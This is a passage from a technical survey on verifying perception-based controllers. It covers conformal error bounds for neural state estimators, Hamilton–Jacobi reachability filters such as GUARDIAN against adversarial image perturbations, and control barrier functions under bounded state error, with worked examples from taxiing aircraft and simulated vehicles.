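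The 95% is a probability over the procedure of recording 99 images, computing e and then receiving one more image. For the particular set of recordings the engineer has, the share of future errors below e may be higher or lower than 95%, typically by about two percentage points when N is 99. The guarantee also does not hold separately for each kind of image. If 4% of images show a runway crossing and the network is badly wrong on all of them, the error can stay below e for 95% of images overall and still exceed e at every crossing.

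Images from the network's training set are not exchangeable with new ones, because training has reduced the errors on them. Consecutive frames from one run also tend to have similar errors. A shadow that causes a large error on one frame probably does the same on the next fifty, so 5,000 frames from one run may contain less information than 50 frames from separate runs.

### From one image to a whole run

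A controller needs e to hold at every step. Suppose it holds with probability 99% at each of 100 steps. The probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities (the *union bound*), which here is 100 × 1% = 100%, so this bound guarantees nothing about the whole run. If failures at different steps were independent, e would hold throughout in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of runs. But they may not be independent, and in the worst case every run contains exactly one failure.

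The engineer could require a stronger guarantee at each step. A 95% guarantee over 100 steps requires 99.95% at each step, which takes at least 1,999 recorded runs. With only that many runs, the bound for each step is the largest error recorded at that step.

A better solution is to give each run a single score, its largest error at any step. The runs are exchangeable if their starting states and conditions come independently from the same distribution and the same controller drives them all. The frames within a run can depend on each other in any way. Nineteen runs are then enough for a finite bound that holds throughout a new run with probability 95%. The bound applies only to runs of the recorded length. At ten steps a second, 100 steps cover only ten seconds of taxiing, so the engineer should record the whole route from gate to runway.

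### How far to trust the largest recorded error

The conformal guarantee averages over all the recordings the engineer might have made. An engineer who prefers a statement about the recordings in hand can use a short calculation from *Set-based State Estimation for Unknown Dynamical Systems from Noisy Output Data* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026). The paper applies it to simulated sensor noise, but it works equally well for estimation errors.

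Let e be the largest error in N independent runs, and let v be the probability that a new run exceeds e at some step. We want to know how large v could be. Choose a level q that a new run exceeds with probability exactly 2%. For v to be greater than 2%, e must be below q, so all N recorded runs must have stayed below q. The probability of that is 0.98ᴺ. In general, the probability that v is greater than some value is (1 − that value)ᴺ. Setting this equal to a small number β gives

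v ≤ 1 − β^(1/N), with confidence 1 − β

For 500 runs and β = 0.001, the limit is 1 − 0.001^(1/500) = 0.0137, or about 1.4%. In 999 out of 1,000 such experiments, then, at most 1.4% of future runs will contain an error greater than e. For the same data and e, the conformal formula gives a lower failure probability of 1/501, or 0.2%, because it averages over all the sets of runs the engineer might have recorded.

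Raising the confidence by reducing β to one in a million only doubles the limit, to 2.7%. But the limit is roughly proportional to 1/N, so reducing v to 0.1% with β = 0.001 takes about 6,900 runs. At an airport with 1,000 taxi runs a day, even 0.1% allows an average of one run a day in which the state set may not contain the aircraft's true state.

### Bounds that differ by region

With one score per run, the network's largest error in each run determines the bound e for every state. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, instead divide the state space into M regions and compute a separate bound for each. For each region, they take the largest error in every recorded run while the system was in that region, and they apply the conformal formula to these scores with δ/M in place of δ. By the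 union bound, all M bounds hold throughout a new run with probability at least 1 − δ. The union bound now sums over regions, of which there are perhaps seven, instead of over time steps.

Each extra region makes the guarantee for every region stricter. With 1,500 runs and δ = 0.05, a single region uses the 75th largest score, while each of seven regions uses the 10th largest. Dividing the space helps only if the errors differ enough between regions to offset the stricter guarantees.

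A *genetic algorithm* chooses the boundaries between regions. It starts with many random divisions, keeps the better half, and combines and randomly alters those to produce new ones. A division scores well if its bounds are small in the regions the system visits often and early, since an excess in the first steps grows as the analysis continues. The search uses 500 runs, separate from the 1,500 that set the bounds. If it used the same 1,500, it could pick boundaries that happen to give small bounds on those runs, which would then no longer be exchangeable with new ones.

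The test system was the mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from a 400 × 600 greyscale image, and the controller received the true speed. Waite and colleagues trained the network on images without blur and tested it on blurred ones, where its errors varied drastically with position. They used the bounds in a *reachability analysis*, which computes every state the car could be in at each step if the errors stay within their bounds. The bounds have a 95% probability of holding throughout a run, and if they do, the computed sets contain the car's state at every step.

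With seven regions, the widest set over 90 steps was 0.115 wide, on a track 1.8 long. An earlier method by Cleaveland and colleagues, which gives each time step its own bound but uses one score per run, had a maximum width of 0.225. With only two regions the maximum was 0.456, worse than the earlier method. Seven regions of equal size gave 0.203, so much of the improvement came from the choice of boundaries. The analysis took five times as long as with time-based bounds, because it has to split any set that straddles a boundary and follow each part separately.

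The December 2025 follow-up, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, also lets the search divide δ unequally between regions. It adds a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using 21 laser distances, with two-dimensional regions. The table compares the smallest total set size from each method at δ = 0.05, measured as total width for the mountain car and total area for the racing car. Coverage is the share of 2,000 test runs in which the error bounds held throughout.

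| System | Bounds | Size | Coverage | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 h |
| Mountain car | by time step | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 h |
| Racing car | 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 h |
| Racing car | by time step | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 h |

A coverage of 94.2% is consistent with a 95% guarantee, because coverage varies between sets of recordings. On the racing car, the regions hardly reduced the area, but they raised the guaranteed distance between car and wall from 19.8 cm to 21.0 cm. Most errors occurred near the corner, and every car probably reached it at about the same step, so time predicted the errors nearly as well as position did.

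The region containing the true state is unknown at runtime, but a controller can narrow down the candidate regions step by step, as it can with the cell bounds from tiling.

### Perception contracts and their preimages

A *perception contract* describes an estimator's errors more generally, by giving for each true state x a set M(x) of the estimates that the network may produce there. The network's estimate must always lie in M(x), a condition called *conformance*, and the controller must keep the system safe for every estimate in M(x).

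Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, worked backwards from the second condition. They fitted the centre of each set to simulated data, then used software that analyses the controller's code to make the set as large as the controller could tolerate. The system is safe by construction if the real network's estimates stay inside these sets, but how often they do has to be tested. In tests with a lane-keeping vehicle and a robot that follows rows of corn, the estimates stayed inside more than 90% of the time under some conditions, but matched the sets poorly in parts of the state space. Hsieh and colleagues don't try to prove that the estimates stay inside, because nobody can write down exactly how light and road surface affect an image.

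A contract takes the true state as its input, so it cannot be used directly at runtime. Its *preimage* takes an estimate and returns every state that could have produced it. Suppose that, under a contract, the estimate is within 0.5 + 0.1|x| metres of a true offset of x metres. The preimage of a 6 m estimate is then the interval from 5 m, where the permitted error is 1 m, to 7.22 m, where it is 1.22 m. If the permitted error is the same everywhere, the preimage is the estimate plus or minus that error.

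Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, learn the preimage from data. They train a Bayesian neural network on about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states from simulated drives in 20 kinds of weather. At runtime they sample this network repeatedly to get a collection of possible states, and the controller acts as if the riskiest of them were the true state. For a car behind another vehicle, that could be the state with the shortest gap. This keeps the system safe if the collection includes the true state and any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

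They tested the method on simulated cruise control, with three road shapes, six weather conditions and three controllers. All 54 combinations were safe when the controller received the true distances. With estimates from two standard vision networks, only the nine in clear weather were safe. In the other 45, which had varying amounts of fog and rain, the car hit the vehicle in front or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these safe, and the nine in clear weather stayed safe. Journeys in the 33 combinations that became safe took on average only 2.8% longer than with true distances.

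According to the logs, the learned preimage had missed the true state in all 12 remaining failures. On data held back from training, it contained the true state 91.2% of the time. At that rate, a run of 100 steps would have about nine misses on average. The 33 successes suggest that the controller can often succeed despite a miss, but the method does not limit how often misses occur or how large they are. Miao and colleagues point out that any preimage learned from data can miss states. A conformal margin would at least attach a probability to such misses. The designer could run the system several hundred more times, record the farthest the true state fell outside the preimage in each run, and widen the preimage by the appropriate quantile of those distances.

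### Attackers and changes of weather

Unlike a verifier's output bounds, a conformal bound alone doesn't protect against an attacker, who can present the worst image in every run. Two conformal prediction methods address this by using properties of the network. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) runs a verifier either when computing the conformal bound or when a new input arrives, so that the guarantee holds with the chosen probability under any perturbation of limited size. If the score is the estimation error, the second option amounts to widening the verifier's output bounds by a conformal e, which gives the state set. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) includes a method that leaves the ordinary bound unchanged and calculates how far its probability could fall under attack, for every perturbation size at once. Both guarantees apply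 to single inputs, so a designer would still have to extend them to whole runs.

A change of weather affects proved and statistical bounds in more similar ways. The output bounds remain sound in fog, because they concern only the network and the box around the received image. But e may no longer be valid, whether it was proved or estimated from data. A proof based on a drawing of a clear runway does not cover a foggy one, and neither do recordings from clear days. Even with recordings from mixed weather, a 95% bound can fail in every foggy run if only 3% of the recorded runs were in fog. The designer would have to record enough runs in each kind of weather to compute a separate e for it, then use the largest of these or the one for the current weather.

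The bounds can be valid even if the weather differs from that in the network's training images. The mountain car's network was trained without blurred images, but its bounds were still valid because the recordings used to compute them contained the same blur as the tests.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, aim for a safety guarantee that adjusts when conditions change. They divide the states and estimates into a finite number of cells and use recorded runs to estimate how likely the system is to move from one cell to another. Because the data are limited, they give each probability as a range. They then use these ranges to compute bounds on the overall probability of staying safe. During operation, they use new data to check how well the ranges fit the current environment and adjust the guarantee accordingly.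 The guarantee is a probability for the system as a whole, not a set of states that a controller can use at the next step.

### Adding a statistical e to verified bounds

If e is estimated from data, the containment argument's assumption about the error on clean images holds throughout a run with probability 1 − δ. In any run where it holds and the output bounds are sound, the state set contains the true state at every step, for every perturbation within ε. The state set is therefore valid throughout at least a fraction 1 − δ of runs.

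Pantazis and Chong combine such guarantees by building a set of states from two bounds, one on the system's outputs and one on the sensor noise. They prove that the probability of missing the true state is at most the sum of the probabilities that each bound fails, even if the failures are not independent. A bound that is certain to hold, such as one from a sound verifier for the taxiing aircraft, adds nothing to the sum. If ε also comes from 500 recorded runs, because the camera's noise has no fixed maximum, each of the two bounds may fail in up to 1.4% of runs. The set then contains the true state in at least 97.2% of runs, with 99.8% confidence.

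The 97.2% is a share of runs. It is not the probability that the aircraft is inside a particular state set, such as one that puts the current offset between 4.2 m and 8.8 m. At a runway crossing, the set could be wrong nearly every time.

Waite and colleagues assume that the same controller drives the recorded and the future runs. A safety filter can violate this assumption by replacing commands, which changes where the aircraft goes and which images the camera records. The filter's behavior also depends on e, so e and the runs used to estimate it depend on each other. The designer can avoid this circularity by fixing e first and then making 500 new runs with the filter active. If no error in those runs exceeds e, the earlier calculation applies, and with 99.9% confidence at most 1.4% of future runs will have an error above e.

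An attacker can invalidate the guarantee without exceeding ε. The state set that Rober and colleagues use in GUARDIAN allows for the altered estimate, but the attack may still influence the commands that the filter lets through and steer the aircraft to places where the network is inaccurate on clean images. The clean images in an attacked run then come from a different distribution than the recorded ones, so the probability attached to e no longer applies. Recording runs under simulated attack covers only the attacks that the designer thought of.

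The designer could avoid this problem by making the probability independent of the aircraft's route. For each of many days, the designer could measure the network's error at every position and heading on a fine grid and use the largest error as that day's score. The resulting e would hold on a new day, with the chosen probability, at every point on the grid, wherever an attacker steers the aircraft. The designer would still need a margin for states between grid points, and each score would require a survey of the whole runway. In a simulator, the survey takes only computing time, but the probability then applies to simulated days.

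## Filtering commands with a reachability value function

A valid state set contains the aircraft's true state, but it does not show which steering commands are safe. An aircraft 2 m from the runway edge has enough room if it is rolling parallel to the edge, but not if it is heading 30° outwards. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from optimal control, gives each state a number that accounts for heading as well as position. A designer computes these numbers before deployment, and a safety filter looks them up at every control step.

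### The value function

Let c(x) be the safety margin in state x, which is negative if the state is outside the limits. For the taxiing aircraft, it is 10 m minus the distance from the centreline. Let f(x, u, d) be the state one step later if the controller issues the command u and a disturbance d acts on the plant. The disturbance stands for wind, worn actuators and errors in the model, and it has to stay within fixed limits. The designer then computes

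V₀(x) = c(x)
Vₙ₊₁(x) = min( c(x), max over u of [ min over d of Vₙ(f(x, u, d)) ] )

Vₙ(x) is the smallest margin over the next n steps if the commands are the best possible and the disturbances the worst possible. The minimum over d is inside the maximum over u, so the disturbance can respond to the command. Vₙ never increases as n grows, and its limit V is the *value function*. The states with V ≥ 0 form the *maximal safe set*, which contains exactly the states from which the controller can keep the plant within its limits forever, even under the worst disturbances.

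In the taxiing model that Rober and colleagues use, the aircraft moves at a constant 5 m/s, with ten control steps per second and a rudder limit of 12° either way. Small disturbances act on position and heading. Suppose the aircraft is 8 m to the left of the centreline and heading 30° to the left. V₀ is 2 m. The aircraft moves another 0.25 m left in the next step whatever the rudder does, so V₁ is 1.75 m and V₂ is 1.50 m. Full right rudder turns the aircraft by at least 1.16° per step. By the time it is parallel to the edge, it has moved about 3.5 m further left, so V is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 m. At an offset of 6 m with the same heading, V is 0.5 m.

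A computer usually stores V at the points of a grid. A grid with 101 points per variable has about a million points for three state variables and about a trillion for six.

### Filtering with a point estimate

An ordinary reachability filter passes the controller's command u if the next state is certain to be in the maximal safe set:

min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) ≥ 0

Otherwise it issues the command that maximizes this minimum. If the aircraft starts in the safe set, some command always passes the test, so the aircraft never leaves the set.

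In practice, the filter has to use the estimate x̂ in place of x, and the argument no longer works. Suppose the aircraft is 6.4 m to the left and heading 30° left. V is then about 0.1 m, and only a right rudder angle of about 7° or more keeps the aircraft in the safe set. If an attack moves the estimate to 2 m left and straight ahead, the steering rule outputs 1.5° of right rudder. This command is safe at the estimated state, so the filter passes it. One step later, V at the true state is about −0.1 m, and there may be no way to keep the aircraft on the runway.

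Ordinary sensor noise can cause the same failure. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, simulated a quadrotor flying towards a goal behind an obstacle, with a noisy position estimate and worst-case wind. The quadrotor hit the obstacle in all 2,000 runs without a filter, and in 70.8% of runs with an ordinary filter that used the estimate. On average, the filter first acted when the quadrotor was 0.78 m from the centre of the obstacle, which had a radius of 0.5 m. By then the true state could already be outside the safe set.

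### Checking every state in the set

GUARDIAN replaces the single state in the test with the whole state set X:

Φ(X, u) = min over all states s in X and all disturbances d of V(f(s, u, d))

If Φ(X, u) ≥ 0, the filter passes u. Otherwise it issues the command u* that makes Φ(X, u) as large as possible.

In the last example, suppose the state set contains offsets from 1 m to 7 m to the left and headings from straight ahead to 32° left. The worst state in this box is the corner at 7 m and 32°. With 1.5° of right rudder, V after one step from that corner is about −1.2 m, so the filter rejects the command. Full right rudder gives −0.9 m, the highest value any command can give, so the filter issues it even though it also fails the test. From the true state, at 6.4 m and 30°, full right rudder leaves V at about 0.1 m, and the aircraft is still in the safe set.

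Near the left edge, V falls as the offset and the leftward heading grow, so the filter only needs to check one corner of the box. In general, a program has to search the set for the worst state. Rober and colleagues suggest derivative-free optimisation, which evaluates V at selected points and can miss the worst state. The minimum it returns would then be too high, and the filter could let an unsafe command through. A designer who interpolates V linearly between grid points can avoid this by taking the smallest stored value over every grid cell that the next state could reach.

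### Why the true state stays safe

V describes what a controller could achieve if it received the exact state at every future step. If V is non-negative for every state in the uncertainty set, each state has some safe command, but different states may need different commands. Rober and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, their filter still keeps the true state in the maximal safe set.

Assumption 1 requires V to be smooth in the region around the safe set's boundary. It also requires that any convex group of states in this region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its members) have one command direction that never lowers V at the next state, whichever state in the group is the true one and whatever the disturbance. Near the left runway edge, this direction is to the right. A designer can check the assumption before deployment.

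Assumption 2 limits the size of the state set. Some states are so far inside the safe set that any command keeps them safe for at least one more step. Whenever the filter has to replace a command, the remaining states in the state set must all fit into one convex group of the kind covered by Assumption 1. Whether they do depends on how sensitive the network is to the current image, so a program has to check this at runtime.

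The proof is by induction. Suppose the true state x is in the maximal safe set at some step. If the filter passes the command, then Φ(X, u) ≥ 0, so every state in X, including x, leads to a next state where V is non-negative.

If the filter replaces the command, x may be far enough inside the safe set that any command is safe. If not, x belongs to the convex group. Say the group's safe direction is to the right. More right rudder never lowers V after any state in the group, so it never lowers the minimum over the group either, and the filter issues full right rudder. (If several commands tie, the filter has to choose the extreme one, which the proof takes for granted.) Because x is in the safe set, some command u† would keep it there. Nobody can compute u† without knowing x, but full right rudder is at least as far to the right as u†. Therefore

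V(f(x, u*, d)) ≥ V(f(x, u†, d)) ≥ 0 for every disturbance d

and the next state is in the safe set as well.

The discussion at the end of the published proof mistakenly states that Φ(X, u*) is non-negative even when it is negative. The proof itself establishes the inequality above, which concerns only the true state and can hold when Φ(X, u*) is negative.

In the example, the corner at 7 m and 32° makes Φ negative. This corner is outside the maximal safe set, and by the induction the aircraft is inside it, so the corner cannot be the true state. Including the corner in the minimum only pushes the command further in a direction that is also safe for the true state.

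The induction requires a starting state in the safe set and a valid state set at every step. If a state set does not contain the true state, the aircraft may leave the safe set at that step. If it stays inside, the guarantee resumes with the next valid state set, because the proof relies on earlier steps only to establish that the aircraft is still in the safe set.

### When the state set reaches both edges

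The one-dimensional system from the earlier worked example shows how large a state set can be. The state x must stay between −1 and 1. The command is a speed of up to 1 in either direction, the disturbance adds up to 0.01 to it, and each step lasts 0.01 s. In one step x can move by at most 0.01 × (1 + 0.01) = 0.0101, so any state between −0.9899 and 0.9899 is safe for one more step under every command. Rober and colleagues show that their guarantee holds unless the state set extends beyond both of these values.

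For an estimate of −0.95, the state set runs from −1.346 to −0.557. More than two fifths of the set is outside the corridor, but only past one edge. The filter issues a speed of +1, which moves the true state inwards wherever it is in the set.

A state set from −1 to 1 does not meet the condition. To overcome the disturbance, the speed has to be −0.01 or lower if x is 1 and 0.01 or higher if x is −1, so no single command works for both. The filter issues a speed of 0, and the disturbance can push a state at either edge out of the corridor by 0.0001 per step.

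A state set that extends further past one edge of the corridor than the other can be more dangerous. If the set runs from −1.05 to 1.2, the worst state is on the right, so the filter commands a speed of −1. If the true state is −0.995, this command moves it to about −1.005, outside the corridor. An attacker who can make the set extend further past the edge farther from the true state could exploit this. With this sensor, however, a state set reaches both edges only if ε is at least about 0.75, more than seven times the 0.1 used in the example.

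On the runway, the conflict can arise even when the state set is well away from both edges. Suppose the set contains offsets up to 6.4 m on either side and headings up to 30° either way. It stays 3.6 m from each edge, but it includes the state at 6.4 m left and 30° left, where the aircraft needs right rudder immediately, and its mirror image, where the aircraft needs left rudder. The filter's rule for choosing commands does not detect this conflict, so the designer has to add a check of Assumption 2 and decide what the aircraft should do when the assumption fails. The filter cannot brake in the taxiing model because the speed is constant.

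*Safety Control of Positive Monotone Systems with Bounded Uncertainties* (2016) considers systems in which raising the state or the disturbance never lowers any later state. If such a system has limits on only one side, then under the paper's assumptions a controller can keep it safe without measuring its state. The intuition is that if the only danger is the state getting too high, commands that are safe for the highest possible state are safe for all the others.

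Past observations can help when two states do need different commands. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021) gives an example with six states. With perfect information, a controller can stay safe from states 1 to 4. With imperfect observations, one controller is safe from states 1, 2 and 3, and another from 1, 2 and 4. State 1 always leads to state 3 and state 2 always leads to state 4, so a controller that stores its starting state can tell 3 and 4 apart and is safe from both 1 and 2. A controller that starts in state 3 or 4 has no such information. GUARDIAN's filter uses only the current state set. If it also used the previous set, it could discard states that the aircraft could not have reached in a tenth of a second. Sometimes this would remove all the states that need one of the conflicting commands.

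### Why the theorem covers only one command variable

The proof assumes that the command is a single number, such as a rudder angle. In that case, an extreme command in the shared safe direction is at least as good as any other command for every state in the group. With two command variables, the filter can fail even if a shared safe direction exists.

For example, suppose the variables are a and b, both between −1 and 1, and the state set contains the true state and another state far outside the safe set. One step later, V is

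−3 + a − 0.1b after the other state
−0.5 + b after the true state

Raising a and b by the same amount raises both values, so there is a shared safe direction. But the first value, which comes from a state that cannot be the true one, is lower than the second for every command, so the filter maximises it and issues a = 1 and b = −1. This command is unsafe because it takes the true state to one where V is −1.5, whereas b = 1 would have made V 0.5.

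Rober and colleagues say their approach may still work in practice with several command variables, and they plan to extend the theory to that case. Until then, a designer can sometimes split a system into parts with one command variable each, as the team did in their landmark experiment.

### The taxiing experiment

Rober and colleagues tested the filter on 8 × 16 images from the X-Plane 11 flight simulator, against the attack with ε = 0.021 that drove the unfiltered aircraft off the runway. At every step, the attack used a gradient search for the change that would bring the network's estimate closest to a state the attacker chose. Starting from the same state, the aircraft with the filter stayed within the 10 m limit. The calculations took about a third of each control step.

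Between 233 m and 236 m along the runway, part of the state set lay outside the safe set because the network had suddenly become more sensitive. The filter commanded full right rudder there, as in the example above.

This run had only one true path, so the researchers also tested other paths consistent with the same images. They simulated 100,000 paths from random states in the first state set, using random disturbances and the commands from the original run. If a path left the current state set, the program moved it back in, because a state outside the set would have been inconsistent with the image. All 100,000 paths stayed safe, including on the 3 m stretch where the state set did not.

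These simulations support the theorem's explanation, but they test it under milder conditions than the worst case it covers. The disturbances were random, and all the paths came from a single attacked run. Paths that were moved back into the state set also don't strictly follow the equations of motion.

### The landmark experiment

The second experiment uses the vehicle that measures its distance to four landmarks. Its state is its position and velocity in two directions, and the controller commands an acceleration of up to 5 m/s² in each. The vehicle must stay inside a 10 × 10 m square. Acceleration in one direction doesn't affect motion in the other, and each side of the square limits only one coordinate, so Rober and colleagues could build a separate filter for each direction. A vehicle moving towards an edge at 2 m/s, for example, needs 0.4 m to stop, so V is about 0.4 m less than the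 distance to that edge.

The controller was designed to follow a roughly circular path. The attack changed each distance by up to ε = 0.05 and pulled the estimated position towards the centre of the circle, so the controller steered the vehicle outwards. Rober and colleagues made twenty runs with each filter for two landmark layouts, one square and one triangular. GUARDIAN's filter kept every run inside the square, but the ordinary filter did not.

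The triangular layout led to larger estimation errors than the square layout, especially near the top left and bottom right of the path. The state sets were larger there too, and GUARDIAN's filter moved the vehicle further from the edge than it did with the square layout. The sets' volume roughly follows the condition number of the Fisher information matrix, which is the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest and can be computed from the sensor's formula. At the centre of a square of landmarks, a small move in any direction has the same overall effect on the measurements, so the ratio is 1. At a point in line with three landmarks and at a right angle to the fourth, a 10 cm move along the line changes three distances by 10 cm each, while a move across it changes only one, so the ratio is 3.

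The match suggests that much of the variation in the sets' size comes from the sensor's geometry, which no verifier can improve. But neither quantity alone determines how cautious the filter has to be. A state set that is elongated parallel to the nearest edge has little effect on the filter, while one of the same volume that extends towards the edge can force it to act.

### Verifying a fixed controller in advance

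Lin and colleagues also use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability for systems with uncertain state estimates, but at design time. They point out that the standard method assumes the controller has the true state, and that dropping this assumption changes the underlying game. They avoid the problem by analysing a controller whose command for every estimate is already fixed. If r is the estimation error and K the controller, the recursion in discrete form is

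Wₙ₊₁(x) = min( c(x), min over d and r of Wₙ(f(x, K(x + r), d)) )

Because the controller is fixed, W takes the worst case over the disturbance and the estimation error, with no maximum over commands. It is non-negative at the states from which this controller stays safe against every combination of disturbance and error. The result applies only to this controller, whereas GUARDIAN's filter can correct any controller's commands.

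Their taxiing study uses the same steering gains as GUARDIAN, written in radians. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. They set the limits on r to contain a chosen share of the network's errors on test images. The aircraft provably stays on the runway for 20 s when the limits contain up to 99.68% of the errors, but not when they contain 99.7%. Because the controller is simple enough for an exact analysis, the method also produces a sequence of errors that takes the aircraft off the runway. The successful proof does not cover the roughly 3 in 1,000 test images with larger errors, or an attack that causes errors beyond the limits.

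A designer can use the same calculation to choose better gains. Lin and colleagues found gains that remain safe at 99.7%. If the offset gain is too high, the aircraft over-corrects when the estimated offset is wrong. If the heading gain is too high, the aircraft can appear aligned with the centreline while it drifts off the runway.

In Lin and colleagues' second study, a rover drives between obstacles at night. In the dark, its position error can grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. For each state, they computed how long the rover can drive in the dark before it might enter a state that would be unsafe even with perfect estimates. The rover uses this time limit to turn on its headlights only when necessary.

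One of the two controllers in this study is a neural network. For each of 100 million combinations of state and time, α,β-CROWN bounds the commands that the network could issue given the possible estimation errors. The reachability analysis then treats every command within those bounds as possible, which is sound but adds conservatism. In a simplified version of the problem, the star-set tool NNV found unsafe sets with 1.9 to 3.2 times the volume of those found by this analysis. For the other controller, which plans its path by optimisation, simulating 10,000 random error sequences per state missed many of the unsafe states that the analysis found.

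A designer could probably apply the same idea to an aircraft with GUARDIAN's filter, since the filter is also a fixed rule. The adversary could choose any state set that contains the true state and is within a size limit. If the analysis proved the aircraft safe, the runtime program would only have to check the size of each state set instead of checking Assumption 2.

### Adding the uncertainty to the value function

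Paudel and Borquez change the game itself. Their value function depends on the estimate and its covariance matrix Σ, which describes how uncertain the estimate is. The estimator, usually a Kalman filter, supplies both. When a measurement arrives, the estimate moves by an amount that depends on the difference between the measurement and its predicted value. The method lets an adversary choose this difference within κ standard deviations, where κ is a number set by the designer. It also replaces the safety margin with

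margin at the estimated position − κ√λ

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the position part of Σ. The value function therefore accounts for how the uncertainty will change along the way, as well as its current size.

If the errors are Gaussian and Σ is correct, the true position in two dimensions is safe with probability at least 1 − exp(−κ²/2) at any given moment. This is 86.5% for κ = 2 and 98.9% for κ = 3. The probability of a collision at some point during a run can be higher than exp(−κ²/2), and this result does not bound it.

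In the quadrotor simulations, collisions fell from 70.8% to 1.55% of runs with κ = 2 and to none with κ = 3. A simpler filter, with a fixed margin based on the largest covariance considered, also had no collisions with κ = 3, but it kept the quadrotor an average of 0.79 m from the obstacle instead of 0.49 m.

The quadrotor's value function has nine variables instead of six, too many for a grid, so Paudel and Borquez trained a neural network to approximate it. The guarantee therefore also depends on that network's accuracy. In a pursuit problem with six variables, they compared the learned unsafe sets with a grid solution where one was feasible, and the overlap was 92% to 95% of their combined area. Treating every measurement as adversarial also makes the method cautious. In the pursuit problem, which has deliberately large sensor noise, the unsafe set averaged 14 to 37 times the area of the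 ordinary one, depending on the covariance.

A learned state estimator with verified bounds has no covariance equation, and the size of its next state set depends on an image that has not yet arrived. In the one-dimensional example, the width of the state set is a known function of the state and the sensor error, so a designer could include it in the value function. For a camera, the designer would first have to bound the size of the state set across the state space, for example by dividing the space into small cells, as Yang and Rinard do to bound the network's error.

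## Barrier functions, predictive control and backup controllers under bounded state error

Computing a value function on a grid takes too long for systems with many state variables. A *control barrier function* avoids the grid, because a designer can often write one as a formula. The function measures how far a state is from danger, and the safety filter limits how fast that measure can fall.

### The barrier condition for a known state

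Let h(x) be non-negative in the safe region and negative outside it. If the plant obeys ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, then h changes at the rate F(x) + G(x)u, where F is the rate with no command and G is the effect of each unit of command. The barrier condition is

F(x) + G(x)u ≥ −a h(x)

where a is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the edge of the safe region, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all, so the state cannot leave. For h to be a valid barrier function, every state needs a command that satisfies the condition. The filter issues whichever permitted command is closest to the one the controller wanted.

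In the one-dimensional example, x must stay between −1 and 1 and the command is a speed. If we ignore the small disturbance and choose h = 1 − x² and a = 1, then F = 0 and G = −2x. The filter permits an outward speed of up to 0.75 at x = 0.5, up to 0.05 at x = 0.95, and none at x = 1.

For the taxiing aircraft, the distance to the runway edge does not work as h. The rudder changes the heading first and the offset only later, so G would be zero. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, keep a wheeled robot within 1 m of the middle of a corridor with

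h = 1 − z² − z v sin θ

where z is the offset, v the speed and θ the heading. This is the margin 1 − z² plus half its rate of change, so h reaches zero before a robot that is heading for the wall gets there.

An ordinary barrier filter evaluates the barrier condition at the estimated state. With the one-dimensional sensor, an estimate of −0.95 can come from a true state of −1.346. The filter would then permit an outward speed of 0.05 even though the true state is already outside its limits.

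One remedy is to require the condition for every state in the state set. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) start from this requirement in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, but they note that it is difficult to verify for an arbitrary h or to impose in a fast optimisation. They replace it with a stricter condition that uses only the estimate and a bound on its error.

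### Subtracting a margin for the error

Let r be the largest possible distance between the estimate and the true state, which may vary from one observation to the next. The *measurement-robust* condition is

F(x̂) + G(x̂)u + a h(x̂) − r (Lip_F + a Lip_h + Lip_G |u|) ≥ 0

Each Lip is the Lipschitz constant of the function in its subscript. Between x̂ and the true state, F can change by at most r × Lip_F, and the other two functions are bounded in the same way. So if this condition holds at x̂, the ordinary condition holds at the true state. The last term grows with the size of the command because a larger command amplifies any error in G.

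A verifier's state set gives r, the distance from the estimate to the farthest state in the set. At an estimate of 0 with ε = 0.1, the set runs from −0.328 to 0.269, so r = 0.328. With h = 1 − x² and a = 1, both Lip_G and Lip_h are 2 inside the corridor. The condition becomes 1 − 0.656 − 0.656|u| ≥ 0, which limits the speed to 0.52. Checking every state in the set would permit the maximum speed of 1 in either direction. The margin is more conservative because it combines the worst case for each function, even if no single state produces them all.

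If r is too large, no command satisfies the condition. Dean and colleagues show that with unlimited commands, one exists whenever r is smaller than either

|G(x̂)| / Lip_G or (F(x̂) + a h(x̂)) / (Lip_F + a Lip_h)

In the example, these limits are |x̂| and (1 − x̂²)/2. The filter tolerates an error of up to 0.5 at the centre of the corridor, and its lowest tolerance anywhere is 0.41. Designers often add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition for a large penalty instead of returning no command, but the guarantee then no longer applies in its original form.

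Dean and colleagues also use these limits to specify how accurate the perception model must be. Where the filter tolerates only a small error, the designer should collect more training images. Under their model of how errors shrink with data, the number of images needed near a state grows with the inverse square of the remaining tolerance.

In a simulation of a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance, a model trained on 800 images estimated the vehicle's position and pitch from a camera. The ordinary filter let the vehicle leave its safe region, while the measurement-robust filter, which assumed r = 0.2, kept it inside. The largest error in the successful run was 0.201, slightly more than the theorem allows, so the filter had some margin in that run. The Lipschitz constants came from sampling on a grid, which can miss the steepest point. A proof would require bounding them, for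 instance with a verifier that handles derivatives.

### Treating the error as a wrong command

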